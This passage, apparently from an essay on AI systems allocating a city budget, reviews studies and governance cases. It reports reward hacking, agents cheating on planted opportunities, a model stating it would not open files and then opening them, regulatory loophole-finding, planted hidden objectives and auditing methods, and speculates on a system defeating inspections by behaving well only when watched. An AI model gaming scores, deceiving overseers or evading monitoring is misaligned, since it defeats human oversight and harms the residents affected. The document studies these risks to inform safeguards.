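| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| By the number of coins given | 3.2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
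| By the share of one's own coins given | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The poorer players do best under the last rule. But the rich player loses by contributing under that rule, and if she stops, there is much less to divide. In the experiment, rich players contributed less under it when the others had less. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of work, explains that the problem is easier when everyone starts with the same amount, because paying people back for what they put in then removes the reason not to contribute, without making anyone richer for having started rich.

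Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on about 4,000 earlier sets of game data to imitate human players. These simulated players were more likely to vote for a rule that paid them more relative to what they had started with. A learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from them. The rule it found pays people mainly according to the share of their own coins they give, but pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half.

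New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under another, and voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66% of 776 votes against equal division, 61% of 740 against division by coins given, and 55% of 1,744 against division by the share of starting coins given. Against that last rule, it got 47% when starting amounts were most unequal, which was not reliably different from a tie.

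Koster and colleagues also tested the AI's rule against human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62% preferred the AI's rule. The referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

To test whether imitating real people had helped, Koster and colleagues trained a second system in the same way, except that its simulated players maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this system paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. In games with real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. The system trained on imitated people won 57% of 736 votes against this one.

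Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system seeking votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In their game, the richest player had some protection because the others needed her coins. A minority that has nothing the majority needs, such as the tenants in the city's poorest district, would not have this protection.

The players also didn't know which referees were human, so their votes show which rule they preferred, not whether they wanted a human or an AI to make it. Koster and colleagues emphasise that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They see their method as a way to design rules that elected people could adopt.

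### Keeping a shared pool going

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the AI managed a shared pool and had to maximise players' earnings instead of their votes. Four players depended on the pool, which started with 200 units. Each round, the manager handed out some or all of it, and each player decided how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it was empty. Earnings were the total that players kept over the whole game, and the AI's objective had no separate term for equality.

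The first experiment had 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four managers:

- An equal manager gave everyone the same share. Players could keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds.
- A proportional manager rewarded players for what they had just returned. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. In 60% of games at least one player lasted to the end, but all four never did.
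- A manager that mixed these two approaches kept all four players going to the end in 30% of games.
- The AI manager kept 65% of games going to the end, with all four players still active in just over half of those.

Under the AI, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional manager, and their earnings had a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The AI typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

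Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a simple formula. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and if the pool contains R units, the weight on equal shares is

w = (R / 200)<sup>22</sup>

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. The weight on equal shares falls to about a third at 190 units and about a tenth at 180. In a new experiment, players kept about as much in total under this formula as under the AI, and the amounts they kept were more equal. After further training, the AI earned players more than the formula did, but again less equally. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they considered fairer and easier to understand.

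This preference is hard to interpret because the players had read how the formula worked but were told only that the AI tried to make everyone as much money as possible. They may have disliked the AI's decisions or the lack of an explanation. Either way, the manager that did best on the written objective was not the one they wanted. The city could use the same approach, letting an AI search for a good way to divide a grant and then adopting a simpler rule that residents can read.

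The simulated players in this study closely predicted real people's results, even under the formula, which had not been in their training data. But Koster and colleagues had recorded thousands of people repeatedly making one kind of decision, while a city has no such records of how residents respond to budgets it has never passed.

The simulations also predicted that games under the AI would last 271 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 251, but people played for only 40 rounds. The session took about half an hour, and the players couldn't talk to one another. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI but fell under the proportional manager. So the AI's success didn't depend on players being new to it. These results are still weak evidence about residents who would have years to study a budget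 system, organise and agree on how to exploit it.

### Language models that hand out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had language models do the allocating. Each of 20 models handed out work to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of very different ability. The work consisted of maths problems and of questions that require facts from several sources, arranged in 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Shi and colleagues treat every task as an opportunity to work, so a recipient who gets more tasks counts as better off. The allocator's score is

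(1 − Gini coefficient of the tasks received) × (correct answers / cost)

The cost of an answer grows with its length. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients raises the return on cost but makes the allocation less equal. The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules. The fairness-first rule gives each task to the recipient that has had the fewest so far, and the efficiency-first rule gives it to one of the recipients with the highest return so far.

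| Allocator | Equality | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The fairness-first and efficiency-first rules both beat every model, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. Models that people rate highly in conversation often did badly. For example, GPT-5-High came last here but was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking.

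Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, because they accept great inequality for the sake of productivity. But no model reached even 60% of the efficiency-first rule's return, so the models gave up equality without gaining much in exchange. Some relied too heavily on recipients' initial ratings and not enough on how well the recipients were doing. The models also had information about only the last three turns, while the fairness-first rule used an exact count of everyone's tasks. Their unequal allocations may therefore reflect poor information as much as a moral view.

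The score is a proxy, and which rule wins depends on its exact form. Raising the return to the power 1.2 before multiplying it by equality would put the efficiency-first rule ahead of the fairness-first rule. The score also lacks the simple meaning that equality times income has in a simulated economy, because it multiplies equality of tasks by the return on money spent. No one has established that a language model benefits from getting another maths problem, and a real worker with plenty of work might not want more.

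Small changes in the instructions changed how the models divided the work. When Shi and colleagues limited explanations to one sentence, the equality of DeepSeek-V3's allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality, or offering rewards for fairness, raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models. It would be hard to hold a budget system to any objective if asking for shorter answers could change its allocations.

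These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well current ones would perform. The dependence on the formula would remain no matter how capable the allocator was.

### Loopholes in real regulations

A council could also try to control a budget system with a rulebook. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model trained only to score well under a set of rules would find the loopholes in them. They took 32 real regulations that institutions had later fixed, removed the fixes, and turned each into a simulation. The model reads the rules and the scoring method, then writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model works out the plan's consequences and calculates the score.

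The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the repairs had closed. In one simulation, it earned points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply. It recommended booking a longer journey with a stop at the real destination, taking only hand luggage and skipping the last flight. It also advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Nine of the ten later repairs addressed loopholes that this plan used.

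The model may have read about some of these loopholes and repairs, which are public, and remembered them. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, those plans covered 54% of the repairs, so training added only about 7 percentage points. They also tested invented rules set in fictional worlds, which the model could not have remembered. The trained model found 52% of the loopholes planted in those rules, while sampling from the untrained model found 61%. The models can therefore find loopholes they haven't read about, but training didn't always make them better at it.

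Liu and colleagues also updated the rules during training. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they added a written ban on it to the rules the model saw next. They did this for 100 rounds in five simulations. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end.

The bans often prohibited a particular plan without changing what made it profitable. For example, if the council banned clinics from splitting one visit into two on the same day, clinics could move the second visit to the next day and still profit from the split, because the city paid per visit.

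The training method also maintained the pressure. A plan that broke a ban earned nothing, while permitted plans earned points based partly on how they ranked against one another. The best permitted plan earned a reward even when no new plan beat the old record. This reward scheme was a feature of the experiment, and a council could remove some of the pressure by no longer rewarding further improvement.

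Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused requests to maximise a score, even though the resulting plans exploited the same gaps.

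The same search could help a council test its own rules before adopting them. In a simulation of drug patents, the model's early discoveries matched a loophole that Congress closed in 2003 and then a practice that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. Its later discoveries matched practices that proposed legislation would limit. Experts would still have to check each discovery, since a plan that works in a simplified simulation may fail in court. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world harm.

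### Governments made of language models

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026), language models played government institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament, each with its own powers and duties. They interacted under one of three sets of rules, which differed in how they divided authority and organised oversight. Another language model checked 28,112 segments of the transcripts for abuses of power. The table gives the share of simulations with at least one failure that met the threshold. The labels for the rules are the researchers' own and do not describe real countries.

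| Model | "Communist" rules | "Socialist" rules | "US federal" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that, except for models that fail almost everywhere, the rules matter more than the choice of model. Rules with distributed authority and collective oversight had the lowest failure rates for most models, which is encouraging for a council that wants to divide an AI's powers. But judging from the percentages, most combinations of model and rules were probably simulated only about ten times, and a single serious passage makes a whole simulation count as a failure.

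Qwen3.5-4B failed every time, possibly because small models are worse at following the procedures, which a judge could mistake for corruption. The researchers instead suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm good rules. This is doubtful because Qwen3.5-4B is small, and the far more capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed much less often. The larger Qwen3.5-9B also had a lower rate of severe corruption than the 4B version under two of the three sets of rules.

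### When the visible score improves and the conduct does not

Giving a system more measures of its results can help it do better. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes a program that controls ten players, who must keep a river clean so that apples grow. Too few cleaners and too many cleaners can produce the same average reward, though they call for opposite corrections. When Gallego also gave the model measures of equality and of how long the apples lasted, it could distinguish the two cases. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the players' total reward was 54% higher with these added measures than with the average reward alone, and equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54.

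Gallego then instructed another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack the experiment, and it found five ways to tamper with the game. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of social welfare, so anyone who watched only those measures would have thought the community was flourishing. Gallego found no such tampering in the ordinary experiments, but the attacks show that adding equality or sustainability to a score offers little protection if the system can alter what the measures are based on.

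In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models on small grid games with two scores, one shown to the model and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. In one game, models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5 mini scored 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. Training smaller models on the visible score widened the gap between the two.

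Part of the gap came from confusion, because the models had not been told what the games were for. Stating the goal of one game raised a model's hidden score from about −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without being told. In a game about interruption, a model did very well on the hidden score, which rewards not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown square for something to collect and walked into it. A council that saw only this score would have concluded that the model accepted human control.

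Çağatan and Zhao could measure these gaps because the games' designers had written down both scores, but a council would have only the visible one.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests current AI agents on ten kinds of task, most of which contain a planted opportunity to cheat. For example, a manager might ask an agent to design a protein as a test of its ability, while a forgotten log shows where to find a colleague's designs. Opening the designs counts as cheating, but noticing the log does not. Nine agents' cheating rates, averaged over the ten kinds of task, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Explicitly telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

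Good conduct in one kind of work was a poor guide to conduct in another. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 0% in five of the ten categories but 62% in mathematical research, where it was supposed to prove an open conjecture without looking up a claimed proof. An agent's own statements could also be misleading. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

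Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity to cheat. The results for older models elsewhere in this section may therefore understate what newer ones would do. The researchers caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. A council running a similar test before adopting an AI budget system would have to guess which opportunities to cheat the job would offer.

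## The record of governments and platforms steered by a number

A council could learn about those opportunities from institutions that have already steered by a number. Governments have steered by growth rates, waiting times and budget savings, and Facebook once used a ranking score to try to improve its users' wellbeing. In several of these cases, someone later compared the number with other evidence, so we have some idea how far it had diverged from the good it was meant to represent.

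### Economic growth, checked from space

Governments want economic growth because it is supposed to make people better off, and investors and citizens judge them by it. Governments also publish their own growth figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported growth with the night-time light recorded by satellites. Growing economies generally give off more light, which a statistics office can't easily fake.

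The comparison covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. When night-time light grew by the same amount in an autocracy and a democracy, the autocracy reported more GDP growth on average. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Over twenty years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

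The lights alone don't prove that anyone lied, since autocracies might grow in ways that produce less light. But according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, differences in economic structure and development do not account for the gap. The gap is also wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or face weaker constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. That pattern is hard to explain without deliberate exaggeration. The 35% is an average, so it doesn't show how much any particular government exaggerates, and the method can't detect exaggeration common to democracies and autocracies.

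Night light is itself an imperfect measure. Gibson explains in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* that the older satellites, whose data Martinez used, produced blurred images and could not tell very bright places apart. Across almost 300 European regions, newer data predicted GDP 80% better. Light is useful as a check partly because nobody has been trying to increase it. A government that expected lenders to judge it by night light could raise the measurement by leaving street lamps on.

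Opposition parties, journalists and independent statisticians can challenge a false growth figure in a democracy, but there may be nobody who can do so safely in an autocracy. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. Publishing more detail may help a little. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks cities by reported GDP and by night light, and treats a city that ranks higher on GDP than on light as a likely exaggerator. Cities that posted specific economic figures on social media exaggerated less, while posts about GDP without figures showed no such correlation. Honest cities may simply be more willing to post their figures, so the correlation doesn't show that posting them reduces exaggeration.

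### Four hours in the emergency department

In the early 2000s, the British government wanted English hospitals to treat emergency patients faster, so it measured the share who spent less than four hours in the emergency department. This share counted towards a published star rating for each hospital trust, and managers whose trusts did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than four hours. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments.

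Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence about how hospitals met the four-hour target for emergency departments. An unusual number of patients left the department just before the four hours were up. Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Some hospitals met a separate target, for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours, by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

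The official figures also showed shorter waits than patients remembered. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, but 19 percentage points is a large gap. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that care did get faster, though probably by less than the official figures implied.

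Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the same spike in departures just before four hours to study whether the target affected patients' health. Without a target, the number of patients leaving at each moment should follow a fairly smooth curve, so they could measure the target's effect from the excess of departures before the deadline and the shortage after it. They estimate that the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, and reduced mortality by 14%.

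The Institute for Fiscal Studies reports in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the share of affected patients who died within a year of their visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. That is a fall of only about 3%, so the 14% presumably refers to deaths much sooner after the visit. The extra care cost £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained, about what the health service normally accepts.

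It isn't certain whether the shorter waits or the additional admissions saved these lives. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. That fits the view that waiting itself is dangerous, but a hospital with very long waits may be overstretched in other ways that also cause deaths.

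Bevan and Hood treat the bunching of patients just before the deadline as a sign of gaming, while Gruber and colleagues use it to measure the effect of a policy that saved lives. Both can be right, but falsifying records alone would not have lowered patients' mortality, so at least some of the change was real.

However, the mortality estimates cover only emergency patients, and targets can do harm elsewhere. One major hospital met a separate target for *new* eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. That is small next to 15,000, but it comes from one clinic in one hospital, and nobody has counted all the harm in the parts of the health service without targets.

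Ministers could have corrected the figures, but good results reflected well on them too. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks an "audit hole" and compare it to Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye. Most of what is known about the gaming came from surveys, inspections and occasional audits. The Audit Commission spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In another investigation, auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly altered their waiting lists, and five of those cases came to light only after outside pressure.

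### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook made an unusually explicit attempt to steer a very large system towards wellbeing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) reported that people were likely to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and that Zuckerberg justified the change by the users' wellbeing. He cited research by Facebook and others that people are happier when they use social media to connect with one another.

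Software can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so the engineers had to choose something it could count. According to internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), an early version of the score gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, and then adjusted the points for how close the people were. Before that adjustment, a post that provoked ten long, angry comments would get 300 points, five times as many as a holiday photo with 60 likes.

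Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Someone at the company asked, in an internal note quoted by CNN, how the team could use "rigorous research and science" to set the weights in so little time. The company told CNN that it had done a lot of research for the change and tested several versions, and that likes and comments had affected the ranking before 2018.

Facebook's researchers concluded that the change was making the site "an angrier place" and that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had pushed its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post that set people arguing about race had done very well while articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had his own reasons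 to complain, since BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook.

Facebook replied, in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that some political divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the ranking for all of them, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the score rewarded people for making others angry. Both sides' evidence is mostly about the tone of posts, though, and posts could become angrier without users becoming less happy overall. To measure the effect on wellbeing, Facebook would have had to compare users who got the new ranking with similar users who didn't.

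Facebook's own researchers noticed the problem, but only its executives could change the score. The Journal reports that the company adopted one of the proposed fixes for posts about politics and health. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it if that would noticeably reduce meaningful interactions, so the company was using the proxy to decide whether to fix it. The public learned of the internal findings only when the documents leaked, more than three years after the change.

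### Robodebt

Australia's welfare system pays people according to their income in each fortnight. In 2015 the government began using an automated method, which became known as Robodebt, to find overpayments. It wanted to recover the money and reduce spending. The method divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26, as Information Age explains. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system raised a debt.

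Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the system calculates that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It counts that A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight she claimed benefits, and sends her a bill. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing in The Conversation, points out that the method assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year begin at different times.

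About 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. Some recipients took out loans or used their pension savings to pay. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices later gave evidence.

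The averaging error was easy to understand, and people noticed it early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite several official inquiries and many administrative tribunal decisions against averaging. A decision cancelled one person's debt but did not oblige the government to stop using the method on everyone else. People who had not appealed had to find old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

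Oversight bodies did not stop Robodebt either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the inquiry severely criticised the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, whose offices exist to protect people from this kind of treatment. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The government's projected savings were unrealistic, but they gave it a reason to continue the scheme.

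The scheme ended after a case reached the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. A *Royal Commission*, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, then heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to a summary of the findings by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

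Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, which is far simpler than artificial intelligence. But the scheme shows how much damage a simple rule can do when officials apply it to hundreds of thousands of people and leave each of them to prove it wrong.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department had good reason to be careful with algorithms. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, an algorithm was central to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned. Rotterdam had used another algorithm to rank welfare recipients, based partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch.

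Amsterdam set out to build a better model, called Smart Check, to decide which new welfare applications needed closer investigation. The aim was to protect vulnerable applicants rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to an account from the Dutch newspaper Trouw published by the Pulitzer Center. The Municipality of Amsterdam wrote in a public register that the model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and that an employee checked every application it flagged.

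The model learned from past applications which ones had needed investigation. This was a proxy too, because staff can find problems only in the applications they choose to look at. In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the city adjusted the training data. It then tried the revised model on real applications from April to July 2023. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, found that the model was still neither fair nor effective. This time it was biased against women and Dutch nationals, and the city dropped it.

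More data might have helped the city, but it couldn't have settled what "fair" should mean. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 applications, and 200 of the first group's and 100 of the second's contain a serious error. A model catches half the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the applications without one. It makes 100 correct and 80 wrong flags in the first group, and 50 correct and 90 wrong flags in the second. People without errors have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in both groups, but a flag is right 56% of the time in the first group and only 36% of the time in the second. A model that catches the same share of errors in each group can't equalise both measures unless the groups have the same error rate or it makes no wrong flags, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

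Amsterdam corrected its mistake far sooner than Australia did. The city had planned its pilot as a test of whether the new method worked better for citizens, so stopping was a normal outcome, and it had not promised large savings. After journalists filed a public records request, it also released several versions of the model and data from the pilot, so outsiders could check its conclusion. The result was still disappointing, since careful people had spent years on the project and avoided many known mistakes.

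### A minister and a wellbeing budget

Unlike those governments, Albania gave an AI system an office, at least in name. In September 2025 it made a chatbot called Diella a minister, with the task of fighting corruption in public purchasing. The national agency for the information society developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). A year later the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders (ABC Color, 2026, *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*). The allegation against the people who built Diella is unproven, but it illustrates a problem with appointing a machine because it can't take bribes, which is that the people who build and maintain it can.

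There is little evidence so far of how Diella would govern. The government has described AI in public purchasing as a goal for the future, including in an undated announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026, 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in a new purchasing system. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions. Calling Diella a minister doesn't settle who is in charge, because a human minister can resign or go to prison and Diella can't meaningfully do either.

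New Zealand came closer to writing a population's wellbeing into its budget. It presented its first Wellbeing Budget in 2019, and a 2020 law required governments to state their wellbeing objectives and explain how these had guided the budget. The law did not specify the objectives. A later government gave its general goals in the New Zealand Government's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) as a more productive economy, more efficient public services and disciplined spending, and declared that these were also its wellbeing objectives.

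The New Zealand Parliament then abolished the requirement through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026 and also ended the Treasury's duty to report on wellbeing. In the National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), Finance Minister Nicola Willis argues that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing.

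New Zealand's objective was so loose that a government could satisfy it by relabelling what it already wanted to do. A strict numerical target would have been harder to satisfy that way but easier to game. The repeal also shows that a mandate can be revoked in practice, since an elected parliament replaced the objective.

### How people found the distortions

A measure can do good even while people game it, as the four-hour target did. Evidence that hospitals gamed the target therefore wasn't enough reason to drop it, and evidence of fewer deaths didn't show that the official figures were accurate. Whether a council should keep a measure like this depends on what would replace it. English patients, for example, had also waited a long time under earlier systems.

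The table compares how people discovered the problems in the five main cases.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Who controlled that evidence | Who could order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in autocracies | Satellite images | Outsiders | The government that published the figures |
| Four-hour target | Patient surveys, inspections and audits | Inspectors and auditors with limited independence | Ministers |
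| Facebook's score | Internal research, then a leak | Facebook, until the leak | Facebook's executives |
| Robodebt | Individual appeals, then a court case | Tribunals and courts | Ministers and the Federal Court |
| Smart Check | A pilot on real applications | The city, which later released the data | The city |

In most cases the decisive evidence came from information the operator had not produced, or from an institution it did not control. Facebook and Amsterdam are partial exceptions because their own staff found the problems. Amsterdam's staff were running a trial that could end the project, while Facebook's were studying a score the whole company already used to judge its work.

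Robodebt's critics had the right evidence years before it ended, but they had no way to stop the whole scheme until the case reached a court that could rule on it. A city would similarly need someone who can discover that its budget system is doing harm and someone who can stop it. An ombudsman who can only write to the council might be able to discover the harm but not stop it.

The list is also biased towards distortions that someone found. If a government has falsified a figure so well that no survey or satellite data contradicts it, nobody can add it to the list. So a council can't use the list to estimate how often such checks succeed, or how often numbers serve their purpose without much distortion.

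### People and simple programs as optimisers

People did most of the optimising in these cases, and the programs were simple by current standards. Robodebt's software had no objective of its own and did not search for ways to avoid the courts. Facebook's ranking software predicted reactions, while publishers and politicians worked out what kind of post it favoured. A capable AI system could both search for what raises the score and act on what it finds.

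Hospital managers also differed from one another. Bevan and Hood describe some as "saints", who report their own failures even when doing so harms them. St George's, a hospital trust in London, twice reported poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work of its own accord. If every hospital used copies of one AI system, the copies would probably share the same habits. They might all be as honest as St George's, but if one learned to keep patients waiting in ambulances, the others could too.

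An AI system might also have less reason to cheat than a manager who fears losing a job, since it would have no career or income to protect. But training it on a score could produce similar behaviour, as happened in several of the experiments with AI agents.

The closest human parallel to a system with a hidden objective is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. He seemed able to stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion. A statistician later showed that routine monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known about the monitoring and its threshold, he would probably have kept his number of victims below it. Version B of the city's budget system, which behaves well only while the council can dismiss it, would defeat a published test in the same way.

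Bevan and Hood suggest making unannounced visits, auditing the data independently and keeping some details of the monitoring secret until afterwards. These measures could also make it harder for an AI system to prepare for a test. But a capable system might predict the visits from the inspectors' travel bookings, or influence the second source of information, as a government might do with street lamps.

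Inspections of human institutions also depend on the people who work there. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip-off from staff on almost every visit. If one AI system did the work of the city's whole finance department, inspectors might have no staff to talk to, only the system.

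## Audits for hidden objectives in trained models

Even if inspectors can interview only the system itself, they could question it thousands of times, search its training data, examine its internal activations as it runs, or retrain a copy and see what it learns. Researchers have tried all of these methods on language models, mostly by building something hidden into a model and asking auditors to find it.

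The council would need such methods because training can install a goal other than the written one, as in the example of the hoarding system. Faulty training examples can also install behavior nobody wanted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) suspected the training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. On such examples, a model scores well by guessing the user's first language from faint clues. This fault was easy to notice because the answers were in the wrong language, but a learned tendency to build up reserves would be much harder to spot.

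### A model that pleases its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective. Language models often learn good conduct from a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when those scores are wrong.

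Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training that planted the hidden objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 errors common to all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors while concealing that it was doing so. A budget system that had learned to please whoever grades its budgets would have a similar objective.

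*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people who didn't know the objective then looked for it, and three found it. That is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and none of them could repeat the audit once they knew the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore replaced the teams with an *auditing agent*, a language model that questions the target, uses tools, forms a hypothesis and tests it. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

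Two tools were key to success. One searched the training data by meaning, so it could find relevant documents even if they didn't contain the auditor's exact words. The other was a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called *activations*, and a sparse autoencoder breaks these down into features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as chocolate in recipes.

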